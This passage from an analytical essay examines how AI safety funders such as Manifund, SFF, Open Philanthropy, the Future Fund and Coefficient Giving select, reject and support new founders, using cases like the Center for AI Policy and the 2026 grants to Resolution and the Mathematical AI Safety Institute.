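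Participants estimated that the programme had put them 11 months ahead on average, and 85 percent said the time in London was at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. People who have just spent months with a helpful team tend to rate it generously, and nobody knows how their year would have gone without it. If the 11-month estimate is right, many of these organizations would have existed anyway, only later. But Mehta said he couldn't imagine Coordinal existing without the programme.

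Seldon Labs invests in companies that sell AI security and helps them find customers and investors. Its first group, which included Andon Labs, Workshop Labs and Lucid Computing, together raised more than $10 million. When a commenter asked how much of this would have happened anyway, co-founder Esben Kran answered that Seldon was responsible for at least $565,000 of direct investment, which is less than 6 percent of the total. Kran also credited Seldon with making one company's funding round succeed and keeping out a predatory investor. Even if Seldon's real effect was several times larger, most of the total was due to other investors' interest in the companies.

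Halcyon Futures and the Future of Life Foundation also help start organizations. Halcyon funds its founders too, so their organizations' survival may owe as much to the money as to Halcyon's judgement. Like Charity Entrepreneurship, the Future of Life Foundation looks for people to lead projects that its staff think the world needs. Neither Halcyon nor the foundation seems to have published how many founders it turned away or how many of its projects closed, so their success rates cannot be calculated.

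Constellation has moved towards founders who are further along. Its earlier Constellation Incubator welcomed people who were still refining an idea. The Founders Residency, whose first session runs from January to July 2027, will take three to six teams that have already decided what to build. It provides desks, advice and introductions but no money, and Constellation expects most of the teams to have funding already. This may be a good use of Constellation's seven floors of experts. Founders don't need previous founding experience, but they do need to have convinced several people before they get in.

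The newest programme is aimed at founders at an earlier stage. AI Safety Founders, a community for people who want to start organizations, opened a two-week co-founder matching sprint in San Francisco on December 3, 2026. *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026) describes how the team advertised it widely and got five sign-ups in two days, three of them spam. The team then emailed selected people directly, filled 30 places within the week and had to turn good candidates away. The open call alone would have led the organizers to conclude that hardly anyone wanted to found an organization. It is too early to know whether the sprint will produce any.

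### Small grants from individuals

Regrantors can test a founder without a course or a committee. Manifund has budgeted $5.2 million for its AI safety regrantors since 2023, and several of their grants went to people with little track record. Neuronpedia's first funding was $2,500 for a game about the inner workings of AI models. The game didn't last, but the project became a research tool that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use. A PhD student and an undergraduate received $190,000 to write a set of test questions about dangerous knowledge, which became a standard in its subfield. ChinaTalk, a part-time publication with a budget of $35,000 a year, received $38,000 and now has five full-time staff.

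Manifund calculated that if its $143,000 grant to Timaeus had been an investment, it would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the whole regranting budget. This calculation treats the size of a later funder's grant as the value of the work. Resolution's $160 million grant also reflects the abilities of people from outside Timaeus. Manifund counts its $335,000 for Apollo Research among its successes, although it admits that Apollo already had $2 million from other funders. The grants Manifund chose to highlight total about 14 percent of the $5.2 million.

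SFF tests its speculators as well as its founders. Each speculator's budget grows or shrinks depending on how evaluators in the next full round rate their grants. In SFF's example, a speculator with $200,000 grants $50,000 to an organization the evaluators like and ends up with a budget of $249,000. SFF can therefore give a new speculator a small budget and increase it later. Speculators can decide on a grant within a week.

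This system's weakness is that the evaluators judge an organization within months, long before anyone knows whether it has made AI safer. A speculator who wants a bigger budget therefore has reason to back whatever the evaluators will probably like, which may not be a stranger with an odd idea. The founder has to fill in the full application first, and SFF warns that a poor rating can damage her reputation. In his published conversation with Habryka, Chen called the application process the most complicated he had ever seen. Habryka has since started Lightcone Commons, a fund that uses the same method of combining evaluators' opinions but, according to Manifund, aims for a shorter application and four rounds a year.

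Small open rounds reach more founders whom the funders don't know, but their evaluators have little time for each applicant. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the programme, which supports many causes, funded 42 of 654 applications. Some of the others had good ideas that the evaluators couldn't examine deeply enough to feel comfortable funding. Grantmaking.ai's round gave 33 projects an average of about $30,000 each, and its grantees have to post public updates every quarter. Those updates could be as valuable as the projects themselves, because any funder can use them to see which grantees keep their promises.

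### How much of the success is selection

Every programme described here chose its people before it helped them, so a high survival rate may only mean that it chose well. This makes it hard to tell from survival rates whether a funder should pay for an incubator or simply give the same people money. The programmes are still evidence that capable founders unknown to funders exist, since Charity Entrepreneurship found some with a few hours of interviews and tests.

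The closest comparison is with people who narrowly missed a place at Charity Entrepreneurship. Savoie, who had by then stepped down, wrote in the discussion of *Why doesn't AIM maintain a near-miss founder pool* that the programme had tried a couple of times to help such people start charities outside it, without especially strong results. He blamed the lack of a cohort, seed donors and time to test partnerships, and guessed that half the programme would produce only about 5 percent of the value. But the selectors had also ranked these people lower than those they admitted, so selection could also explain the results.

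An incubator could separate the two by choosing at random among applicants near its cut-off and following everyone for several years. A rougher comparison is already possible with small grants. Reviewers in the grantmaking.ai round endorsed 91 projects, 58 of which received no money from the round. All the applications are public, so a researcher could check in 2028 which of the 91 are still going and what they have done. The reviewers probably funded their favourites, which would exaggerate the benefit of the money. If the 58 did nearly as well anyway, that would be strong evidence that the founders needed the grants less than they thought.

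## Founders who were turned down

Complaints about AI safety funders are easy to find, but few of the detailed ones come from newcomers who asked for a first grant. People who fail to raise money before starting have no staff to lay off or supporters to rally, so they have less reason to publicize a rejection than an organization that is about to close. Much of the evidence therefore concerns groups that had already received money and wanted more.

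### The Center for AI Policy

The most detailed public dispute involves the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied the US Congress for strict AI safety laws. It wanted to require outside audits of the most advanced AI models, and to let a small government office block a model if the audit was inadequate. In 2025 CAIP needed about $1.6 million a year to keep a team of ten. Eight funders and donors, including Open Philanthropy, Longview and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), declined to fund it. CAIP laid off most of its staff that June, and says it would need about $150,000 a month for at least six months to restart.

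Funders were generous to CAIP when it was new. It began in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience, and its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, was a lawyer who had never formally led an organization. Yet in 2024 several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour call. Green-Lowe estimated that it took about 80 hours to find a new employee and about one hour to raise the money for that person's salary. CAIP had trouble raising more money later, once donors could inspect its work.

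CAIP had held 406 meetings with congressional offices. It reported that three offices had accepted its edits to their draft bills, but none of those bills passed. Its co-founder Thomas Larsen had left within a year. Green-Lowe said Larsen left because political change was harder than he had expected and the daily work didn't suit him. Green-Lowe accepted that the departure counted against CAIP but didn't think it should be decisive.

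Green-Lowe responded to the refusals with a seven-part series on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, and published some of the letters. Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's policy ideas but doubted its political skill and found its lobbying record too weak. It also said it had an especially high bar for lobbying groups, partly because their tax treatment leaves them with few donors. Longview wrote that it knew of more promising opportunities than its donors could fund. The LTFF sent a standard rejection. Green-Lowe objected that no funder had given him a score or a target, so he never knew how many meetings or amended bills would count as success.

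He was right about the missing targets, but Open Philanthropy had told him what it doubted. A former CAIP employee later reported that several people familiar with the funding blamed CAIP's mistakes more than any prejudice against advocacy. The most serious mistake was hiring too quickly, which put people in jobs that didn't suit them. The employee still thought funders set the bar for advocacy too high, and estimated that advocacy received less than 3 percent of AI safety money.

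Readers of Green-Lowe's appeal for donations disagreed about what the refusals meant. One thought about it overnight and gave $10,000. Another took so many refusals as a sign that the funders knew something bad about CAIP and didn't want to publish it. This inference is strong only if the funders judged CAIP independently. But Green-Lowe said that some funders had heard from third parties that CAIP wasn't worth funding, and one of SFF's recommenders admitted relying mainly on what people in Washington said.

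### A census of grantmakers

Green-Lowe suspected that funders undervalued CAIP because most grantmakers had been researchers. He used LinkedIn profiles and official biographies to look up the people who handled AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the LTFF and SFF. He counted someone as a full political expert if they had several years of full-time work in politics or government, including some experience persuading others to adopt a position. He counted people with less experience as fractions of an expert.

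| Background | People | Counted as political experts | Counted as researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear political experience | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two to four years, or unclear | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| About one year in total | 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Mainly research | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 31 | 5 | 19 |

This came to nearly four researchers for every political expert. Green-Lowe had already estimated that AI governance had about three researchers for every advocate, and he concluded that grantmakers were favouring people like themselves.

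The ratio depends on Green-Lowe's choice of fractions. If each of the ten people with about a year's experience counted as 30 percent of an expert instead of 15, the ratio would fall below three. Some of the five unclear cases were jobs that Longview had not yet filled. Even so, very few of these grantmakers had worked in politics for long. Bias is harder to establish. Funders hire largely from the field they fund, so a field full of researchers would produce grantmakers with research backgrounds even if every hiring decision were fair. Green-Lowe also didn't count how many grantmakers had started an organization, which matters more for judging first-time founders.

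Green-Lowe looked for people on AI safety teams who had previously made grants at traditional foundations, and found none. He wanted funders to publish scoring rules like those he had used to help allocate money for homelessness services, under which a housing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many homes as it had promised. He calculated that about half a percent of Open Philanthropy's AI governance giving would provide $600,000 a year to develop such rules. An LTFF manager told him that no functional fund in the world had formal criteria, but Green-Lowe could point to several foundations that did.

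Green-Lowe sent his drafts to the five funders a week before publishing them. Several corrected errors, but he said none answered the main criticism. One grantmaker warned that public complaints would make it harder to recruit people with political experience. In the comments, Habryka wrote that many competent people will advise a funder for ten hours a week, but very few want the job full-time. Assessing a part-time recruit therefore takes a funder as long as assessing a full-time one, for about a quarter of the work. Green-Lowe asked why funders couldn't hire full-time staff from traditional foundations and leave the technical questions to part-time advisers.

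Green-Lowe suggested that funders list the kinds of experience they want and award points for each one a team has. Publishing such a rule would show founders how they would score before they spent weeks on an application, but it could hurt unproven founders, who would score close to zero.

### People who wanted to start something

Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI. She had organized effective altruists at Harvard and worked at the research organization Rethink Priorities, but had never raised money before. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, Elmore wrote that Open Philanthropy gave her nonsensical reasons in 2023 for not exploring a pause. She now believes the funder was protecting Anthropic, but she gives no evidence for this in the post and doesn't say how much money she wanted. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation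 Election*, she attributed the lack of support to "political reasons". Open Philanthropy's staff have explained their general policy differently, saying they were so unsure about the size and nature of the risks that they mostly funded training and basic research, not campaigns for particular measures.

Other donors kept PauseAI US going. It won several Speculation Grants from SFF but nothing in the main round of 2024, and Elmore sought $150,000 for the first half of 2025 in *AMA PauseAI US needs money ask founder exec dir Holly Elmore*. She later had three staff, a budget of $440,000 and a target of $1 million for 2026, and her funders included SFF and the Future of Life Institute. Whether Open Philanthropy made a mistake depends on whether such a campaign makes AI safer, which the two sides already disagreed about.

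Soren Messner-Zidell, a senior director at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, had more than 15 years' experience as a public advocate and hoped to launch an AI safety communications project. According to Green-Lowe, Open Philanthropy negotiated with him for several weeks and then refused without a detailed explanation. He had a long career that the funder could check, so a missing track record probably wasn't the reason. Green-Lowe doesn't report the sum involved, Open Philanthropy's account or what happened to the project.

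The clearest success after a refusal comes from outside AI safety. Austin Chen co-founded Manifold, a website where people bet on future events. In a comment on Linch's list of rejected projects, he recalled that Y Combinator and an effective altruism programme in the Bahamas had both turned Manifold down. He admitted that it had looked "pretty sketchy" when Scott Alexander's ACX Grants funded it. Manifund, which grew out of Manifold, later provided the first funding for Timaeus. The ACX grant thus helped create a funder that backs newcomers, which nobody could have predicted when Manifold applied.

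Some rejected applicants agree with the decision. One recalled a letter in which SFF said the project was not among the best of those it had rejected, so it would get no detailed feedback. The applicant dropped the project in that form and still thinks this was right. People rarely write long posts about rejections they agree with, so public complaints make refusals look worse than they are.

### What applicants object to

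Complaints about long silences are among the easiest to verify. In 2023 an LTFF applicant reported hearing nothing for about four months, despite sending two emails. The fund had put on hold about 40 percent of the applications it considered good enough, because it didn't know how much money it would have. A manager apologized and said the fund had missed the emails. The delay didn't necessarily reflect doubt about the applicant, but the applicant had no way of knowing that. Kim (2026) reports in *What's wrong with grantmaking?* that evaluations at Coefficient Giving still regularly take months.

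The demand for a track record is harder to separate from a judgement of ability. Linch (2022) wrote in *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* that when the LTFF seriously considered a project and rejected it, the usual reason was the person or their fit with the project. Applicants often thought the fund had ruled out their whole subject, when it just hadn't found a suitable person to work on it. Linch conceded that some refusals could reflect poor vetting. Someone who submits a weak research plan might still make an excellent entrepreneur, but the fund's process wasn't designed to identify such people.

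Kim thinks applications require too much of one person, who must work out what the field needs, design a project and be able to run it. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, separates these jobs by paying $10,000 for each project proposal it publishes and then helping to find someone to lead the work. This should help a capable manager who has no original idea about AI, but the institute must still decide whether to trust a stranger with the project. A commenter on Kim's essay would rather give small sums to many people than reject those without credentials, and distrusts references because referees have little incentive to be honest.

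Applicants also suspect that money goes to the grantmakers' friends. Linch at first withdrew from decisions that involved even minor personal connections, but came to think this made the decisions worse, because the person with the connection often knew the most. After that, Linch would withdraw for romantic partners, nearly always for colleagues and housemates, and probably for close friends, but would only disclose weaker ties. Green-Lowe objected that this lets researchers who know each other through work recommend money for each other's projects. Linch's argument is reasonable, but it also implies that a newcomer from outside the field lacks an informed advocate on the committee.

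Private conversations between funders raise a similar problem. When Scott Alexander suggested a confidential channel for asking about applicants, another commenter replied that most reasons not to publish a criticism are also reasons not to share it privately. Linch argued that funders should share evidence of bad character but judge publicly available work independently.

### Why funders seldom give reasons

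Existing organizations also complain about missing explanations. Apart Research, which runs AI safety research events, said in 2025 that Open Philanthropy had not reviewed its work in much depth, so Apart had missed the chance to answer the funder's doubts. Apart also blamed itself for expanding as though its income would keep growing. A reader commenting on *Funding case AI Safety Camp 10*, an appeal by a long-running training programme, had studied the programme's posts about funding but still couldn't fully work out why a large funder would not support it.

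Linch's main defence is that feedback rarely turns a rejected project into an excellent one. To improve someone's plans, a grantmaker has to understand them well, which usually takes several calls. Quick advice can do harm because applicants may follow it just to please a funder. The grantmaker could spend the same hours finding or helping much better projects. Honest feedback is also painful to give because many refusals are about the person rather than the plan.

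A grantmaker whose team had rejected more than 1,600 applications said that giving detailed feedback would significantly reduce what the team could achieve that year. At half an hour each, it would take 800 hours, or half of one person's working year. Writing one sentence for each, at two minutes apiece, would take about 53 hours. SFF's note about where a project ranked among the rejected ones took almost no extra work, because SFF had already ranked the applications. If a funder has time to explain only some refusals, it should start with the applicants who came closest to being funded, because in the Dutch study of young scientists such applicants were less likely than narrow winners to apply again.

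*Reflections on applications rejections and feedback*, by someone who evaluates applications, argues that explaining a refusal isn't hard, because an evaluation isn't finished until the evaluator can say why the applicant failed. This applies to programmes with a fixed standard, but when applicants compete for a limited sum, an evaluator may have no better reason than that others were stronger. The founder of EA Romania wrote *Grantmakers should give more feedback* after seeking an explanation for a refusal at a conference in 2022 and finding many others there with the same complaint. One reader replied that the essay didn't weigh the benefits of feedback against its downsides. A commenter on Linch's essay worried that, in the long term, applicants won't improve their projects if nearly every grantmaker is too busy to tell them what is wrong.

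Publishing the reasons for a rejection is riskier still. Linch wrote that they may include private information, look like an attack on someone weaker, lead other funders to copy a subjective judgement, and discourage good applicants. Open Philanthropy sent Green-Lowe a fuller explanation than most applicants get, and he published it in a post in his series and criticized it line by line. A grantmaker who read that post might well send a standard rejection next time.

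### When a refusal is a mistake

A founder's later success doesn't prove that a funder was wrong to refuse them. Suppose a grant is worth making only if the founder has more than a 2 percent chance of great success, and a funder rejects 500 founders who each have a 1 percent chance. If all 500 find money elsewhere, about five will succeed. Each of those five can truthfully say that the funder missed a great opportunity, but the funder was right to refuse all 500. If 20 had succeeded, the funder would probably have been wrong about the group.

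A later failure doesn't prove much either. CAIP closed because it couldn't raise money, so its closure can't show that funders judged it correctly. Linch reports that other funders paid for many of the projects on the list of refusals, but gives the outcome of only one, where the worries proved unfounded. Hazell's admission that his team rejected proposals that were plausibly good enough is stronger evidence of mistakes, because it comes from a funder.

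These cases suggest that funders sometimes refuse people with substantial experience, explain their decisions poorly and leave applicants waiting for months. Other funders can rescue some of those projects. But none of the cases clearly involves an unproven founder who failed to get a first grant for an AI safety organization and then built a good one with someone else's money.

### Following the near misses

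Funders could find out how many good founders they turn down by tracking applicants who fell just below the bar. They can already identify these people. *The grant decision boundary* describes, in fictionalized form, grants that the LTFF narrowly accepted or rejected over six months. LTFF managers have said that data protection makes it hard to share information about most applicants, so a funder should use the application form to ask permission to contact applicants later.

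The funder would save each founder's score and follow those just above and just below the bar for perhaps five years. Outside judges who didn't know whom the funder had backed would then rate their work. As in the Dutch study, the size of the difference between the two groups would show how much the money mattered. Choosing at random among the founders closest to the bar would make the comparison more reliable, and the funder would lose little because it already considers these projects about as valuable as its alternatives.

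That comparison can't show whether the bar is too high, because founders just below any bar should be nearly as good as those just above it. A better test is to compare founders who barely got a grant with established organizations that barely got one. If the funder holds both to the same standard, the two groups should do about the same amount of good per dollar. If the founders do much more, the funder has been demanding too much of them. Cotra said that Open Philanthropy had a higher bar for people starting organizations, and this test would show whether the extra caution was justified.

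Such a study would need many founders. If 20 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other were running a useful organization after five years, it would need about 80 founders in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the figures were 20 and 30 percent, it would need nearly 300 in each, so several funders would probably have to combine their records.

When grantmakers refuse a founder, they should also record why: doubts about ability, too much risk, possible harm, disagreement over strategy, or no time to investigate. If many of the founders they refused as too risky later did well, the funders were probably too cautious. If most of the successes were founders nobody had time to assess, the shortage of grantmakers would be the better explanation. If hardly anyone in any group built a good organization, even with money from elsewhere, the funders who say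 that able founders are rare would have much better evidence than they have now.

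## What happened when money became easier to get, in 2022 and in 2026

Money for AI safety became much easier to get in 2022, and again in 2026. If funders' caution had been keeping able founders out, many more of them should have come forward each time. If able founders are rare, the extra money should have gone unspent or gone to people funders already knew.

### The Future Fund's open call

The Future Fund launched in February 2022 with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It supported projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects, including work on AI safety. According to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Future Fund*, it planned to give at least $100 million that year and possibly $1 billion.

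By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, according to the fund's review. Anyone could apply through an open call, more than 100 regrantors could recommend grants from their own budgets, and the fund's staff made other grants.

| Method | Grants | Total | Average | Grants for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open call | 69 | $26 million | $380,000 | 15 |
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 | 60 |
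| Staff-led | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million | 1 |

The open call was close to a direct test of whether new founders would appear if a rich funder asked for them. The fund published a long list of projects it wanted, kept the application short and aimed to answer most applicants within 14 days. It hoped to attract people such as technology founders who had read about existential risk but never worked on it. More than 1,700 applications arrived in three weeks, but hardly any came from this group. Most applications that interested the fund came from effective altruists or from people already working on the problems it cared about. Some applicants asked for tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars, though the fund wanted projects that would start small and could grow.

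This is the best evidence from 2022 that able founders are rare, because the fund wanted newcomers and had plenty of money to fund them. But one reader of the review doubted that three weeks was long enough for someone outside effective altruism to develop a good plan, especially alongside a full-time job. Another reader had connections to effective altruism and followed FTX's founder on Twitter, yet first heard of the fund in mid-April, after the call had closed. A cloud engineer with no savings or co-founder would have had those three weeks to notice the announcement, choose a problem and write a convincing proposal.

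The fund also favoured people who had already started. One of its most common complaints was that applications were vague, and it was much more interested in prototypes and first drafts than in descriptions of what someone hoped to do. This is a reasonable way to judge applicants it doesn't know, but few people can build a prototype in three weeks when they only have evenings to work on it.

Most refusals were not due to a lack of money. The first reviewers thought about 20 percent of the applications, or roughly 340, deserved fairly close consideration. The fund paid for 18 percent of those, or about 60, and turned down about 280 promising applicants while it still had plenty to give. The review doesn't report how many of them wanted to start an organization. According to the review, the staff spent much of their time debating borderline cases and could do more than twice as much good per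 hour with their other methods. They had no plans for another open call in the following months.

### Regrantors who went looking

The fund liked regranting best. Future Fund (2022) had announced the programme with 21 regrantors, arguing that large funders aren't always aware of the best opportunities. By June, regrantors' budgets ranged from $100,000 to a few million dollars. The fund usually approved a regrantor's choice within 72 hours, after checking mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community. Critics of cautious funders want a very similar system, in which one enthusiastic person decides and the funder steps in mostly to prevent damage.

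Most of the regrants went to opportunities the fund would not otherwise have known about, and its staff thought the regrants were about as good as its other grants. The checks stopped a few proposals that looked harmful, fewer than the fund had expected. Staff spent less than half as much time per dollar on regrants as on the open call. A reader asked whether the fund's comparisons included the hours the regrantors worked. Including those hours would make the programme look less efficient.

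One regrantor came across a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student, and offered to fund Leach to work on biosecurity full-time. Leach had an offer from a law firm and needed to answer soon. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, and Leach turned the firm down. An open call would probably have missed Leach, who already had a career planned. Another regrantor reported that their first grant had persuaded someone from the start-up world to create a nonprofit.

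In the same months, the fund found more people it didn't know through regrantors than through a public announcement. That difference would be surprising if the only problem were a shortage of able founders, but many of these people weren't founders. Of the 168 regrants, 110 were for less than $50,000, and many paid for a student's summer research or for someone to retrain. Where regrantors did launch new projects, the fund was encouraged because the founders "look impressive based on their previous work", so regrantors may have relied on track records too. Easy access to money also didn't make good projects obvious to regrantors. More than half had made no grants by June, although they were working part-time and had months left.

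A founder also couldn't apply to most regrantors, because the fund kept the list private. Readers thought this was sensible, since applicants who knew who the regrantors were could flatter them or study their writing to tailor a proposal to them, and someone with a bad project could keep applying until one regrantor agreed to fund it. One reader pointed out that the open call had made up for this secrecy by letting outsiders apply, and asked how the fund would find them without it.

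Staff-led grants made up 55 percent of the money. The five that the review lists among the largest total $46 million and went to Longview Philanthropy, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the vaccine company HelixNano, the Atlas Fellowship for high-school students, and the team behind LessWrong. Only the Atlas Fellowship was new, and the fund had expected the best of its staff-led projects to largely get money anyway. This fits the prediction that plentiful money goes to people funders already know. But a handful of busy staff would do the same if they had to spend $100 million in a year, however many able newcomers there were.

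### After FTX collapsed

People in effective altruism were already worried that the Future Fund was moving too fast. Nick Beckstead, who ran the fund, called concerns about quick spending and weak oversight important and reasonable in *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking* (2022). He also warned that bad decisions could affect the whole community. The worst damage came from the donor. FTX collapsed in November 2022, the fund closed, and a jury later convicted the exchange's founder of fraud.

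The collapse also ended a promising experiment. The fund had partly randomized who received a budget and who could only recommend grants, so with a few years of follow-up it might have learned whether giving individuals the final say led to better projects. In June the fund had thought it was too early to judge the new founders' work, and it had planned to review its regrants systematically in the autumn.

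Other funders were badly placed to rescue the projects that had lost their funding. Open Philanthropy's *New roles on my team* (2023) explains that all three people who had handled its technical AI safety grants moved to other roles in 2021. Cotra had only just taken over when FTX failed. The Long-Term Future Fund raised its bar for grants. A founder who had left a job in the summer of 2022 now had to compete with established groups for much less money, and potential founders who saw this had good reason to stay where they were.

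The number of new organizations doesn't follow the money closely. Excluding university groups and government bodies, the public list from September 2025 includes fewer technical organizations founded in 2022 than in 2024, well after the Future Fund had closed. Some of the people the fund paid to study or change careers may have founded organizations two years later, in which case easy money produces founders only after a delay. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 explains the increase at least as well, since it convinced many people that AI was worth worrying about.

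### Larger and faster grants in 2026

The money that arrived in 2026 came mainly from Coefficient Giving, which already dominated the field. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. It said it was hurrying mainly because transformative AI may arrive within a few years and because organizations need time to grow before new donors appear with even larger sums.

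Coefficient Giving also changed how it approves grants. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Investigations are shorter, and some steps that caused delays are gone, "especially for grants clearly above our bar". A founder without a track record rarely looks clearly above the bar, so these changes probably help people with track records most. They could still help newcomers if grantmakers spend the time they save on unfamiliar proposals.

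Much of the time and money has gone to very large grants. Most of the grants over $20 million that Coefficient Giving has made to prevent global catastrophes came in 2026. Its grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Together with the $160 million for Resolution, that is about $298 million for three organizations. Redwood and Epoch were expanding, and Resolution's leader was well known in the field.

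Extra money has therefore not piled up unspent. Existing organizations with ambitious plans can use a great deal of it, particularly when they need expensive computing power and have to compete with AI companies on pay. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to ask for more money for computing and salaries. A funder can increase its spending sixfold in this way without becoming much more willing to back newcomers.

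### Project Tailwind

Coefficient Giving did make a separate effort to find new founders. Project Tailwind, which opened in early September 2026, offers money in three stages.

| Stage | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | Develop an idea, test it and find a team over 9 to 18 months |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | Launch and grow an organization over 18 to 36 months |
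| Scale | $20 million to $200 million or more | Start very large with an outstanding team, or expand a proven organization |

Founders who make quick progress don't have to finish one stage before applying for the next. Coefficient Giving suggests that a founder who has tested a few ideas and found a good one might apply for seed money within three months of receiving a pre-seed grant. Founders can propose projects that aren't on its list, and they can usually work outside the United States. Coefficient Giving prefers nonprofits but will also consider public-benefit corporations, which are companies with a legal duty to pursue a social purpose.

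First-time founders are eligible, but Coefficient Giving seems to want more proof for larger grants. Astral Codex Ten quotes it as offering more than $20 million for "exceptional opportunities where teams have a strong track record". This is consistent with hits-based giving. Even the smallest pre-seed grant is ten times BlueDot's largest rapid grant. A 23-year-old with some clever blog posts would probably still need to start elsewhere, for example with the $5,000 to $50,000 that grantmaking.ai offered in the summer, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441*.

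Tailwind avoids some of the problems of the 2022 open call, such as its three-week application window, although Coefficient Giving may stop taking submissions if it receives too many. Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* describes talent scouts, a bounty for referrals, direct outreach, and pitch days and workshops with other organizations. The scouts can search their own circles much as the Future Fund's regrantors did, but Coefficient Giving's staff still make the decisions. If the staff are too cautious or too busy, more referrals will mostly lead to more rejections.

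To limit the number of submissions, software discards any that seem to be AI-generated or to have no direct connection to catastrophic risks. This should remove some applicants who merely imitate what funders want, but it could also remove an honest founder who used an AI model to improve her English.

By early December 2026, Coefficient Giving did not appear to have published how many people had applied to Tailwind or whom it had funded. Proper results will take years, because a founder who received a pre-seed grant that month and then a seed grant would finish spending the money between early 2029 and mid-2031. Before then, it would be useful to know how many grants went to people nobody at Coefficient Giving had heard of, and whether those people came through the public form or through scouts.

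### Two bold grants to well-known people

The two most striking first grants of 2026 went to Resolution, led by Geoffrey Irving, and to Jacob Tsimerman's Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Both grants came before Tailwind had any results.

Resolution launched as a nonprofit in June 2026 under the name Sequent. It aims to find stronger reasons to be confident that a superintelligent AI would be safe before anyone builds one, using mathematical theory and experiments that AI systems partly automate. It hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million at first and to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. By July it had $160 million from Coefficient Giving, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). That is about four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it launched as a nonprofit.

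Resolution and Coefficient Giving went from their first conversation to a confirmed grant in only six weeks. But according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, only $108 million is guaranteed. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. Coefficient Giving can therefore hold back up to a third of the money if Resolution grows more slowly than planned.

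The Mathematical AI Safety Institute is a smaller bet on a more unusual plan. It will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to learn from AI researchers (Hemmadi, 2026, *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*). Astral Codex Ten quotes its plan to have 30 to 100 mathematicians by September 2027. The first semester starts in January, and the institute will publish lecture notes and blog posts when peer review would be too slow. Coefficient Giving approved the first $10 million 12 days after the first conversation, but the institute was still looking for other funders in November, Jackson reported in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*.

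Both grants look like bets on newcomers until one looks at the founders' careers.

| Founder | New organization | Founded before | Other record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Resolution | Eddy Systems, a start-up | Chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute; led teams at DeepMind |
| Daniel Murfet | Resolution | None known | Former tenured mathematician; research head at Timaeus |
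| Jesse Hoogland | Resolution | Timaeus | AI safety research |
| Jacob Tsimerman | Mathematical AI Safety Institute | None known | Fields Medal; professor at Toronto |
| Andrew Critch | Mathematical AI Safety Institute | Several organizations | AI safety researcher at Berkeley |

Irving isn't a first-time founder. His profile on the start-up jobs site Wellfound, *Geoffrey Irving*, lists him as the founder of Eddy Systems. But he had also helped develop one of the main methods for training AI models to behave well, and then led teams that built some of DeepMind's first large language models. A grantmaker could have learned most of what mattered about him without asking about the start-up.

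Tsimerman is probably a first-time founder, but he isn't unproven. He had already co-written a 2025 paper on ways AI could lead to the death of almost everyone, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. After winning the Fields Medal in July, he announced that he was joining OpenAI, so Coefficient Giving was supporting someone who could easily have worked for an AI company instead.

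He also had an experienced co-founder, Andrew Critch. MATS's *Andrew Critch* lists the Center for Applied Rationality, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the company Encultured AI among the organizations Critch co-founded. Critch has also advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Coefficient Giving had paid the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative to run early MATS programmes, so it could easily find out about Critch's past work. It decided in 12 days partly because it could judge the founders on many years of past work.

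Coefficient Giving was willing to fund organizations that barely existed, on a scale few charities ever reach, but it took much less risk on the people running them. Its boldest bets went to a leading AI scientist and a Fields medallist. Someone who thinks able founders are rare can argue that, even with $1 billion to spend, the funder chose them because few others could do the work. A critic of funders can argue that it chose them because their records were easy to check, and that nobody knows what a less famous person would have done with $10 million. The grants are consistent with both explanations, but they count against the claim that funders dislike large risks of every kind.

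Several members of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, which Manifund's regrantors had helped unproven founders start three years earlier. Without that small amount of early funding, Coefficient Giving might have had a weaker team to support in 2026, or none.

Large grants to known leaders can also reduce the number of new organizations. Resolution wrote that a shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams was one of the bottlenecks to spending money on alignment, and admitted that it might worsen the shortage by hiring the same people. It gives its research directors substantial freedom over what they study and whom they hire. A scientist who might have founded a group of five can instead run one inside Resolution and leave the fundraising to somebody else, which may well be better for the research but means one fewer founder. Resolution also doesn't plan to recruit people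 who need a lot of mentoring, so it won't train many future founders.

### Money from AI company staff

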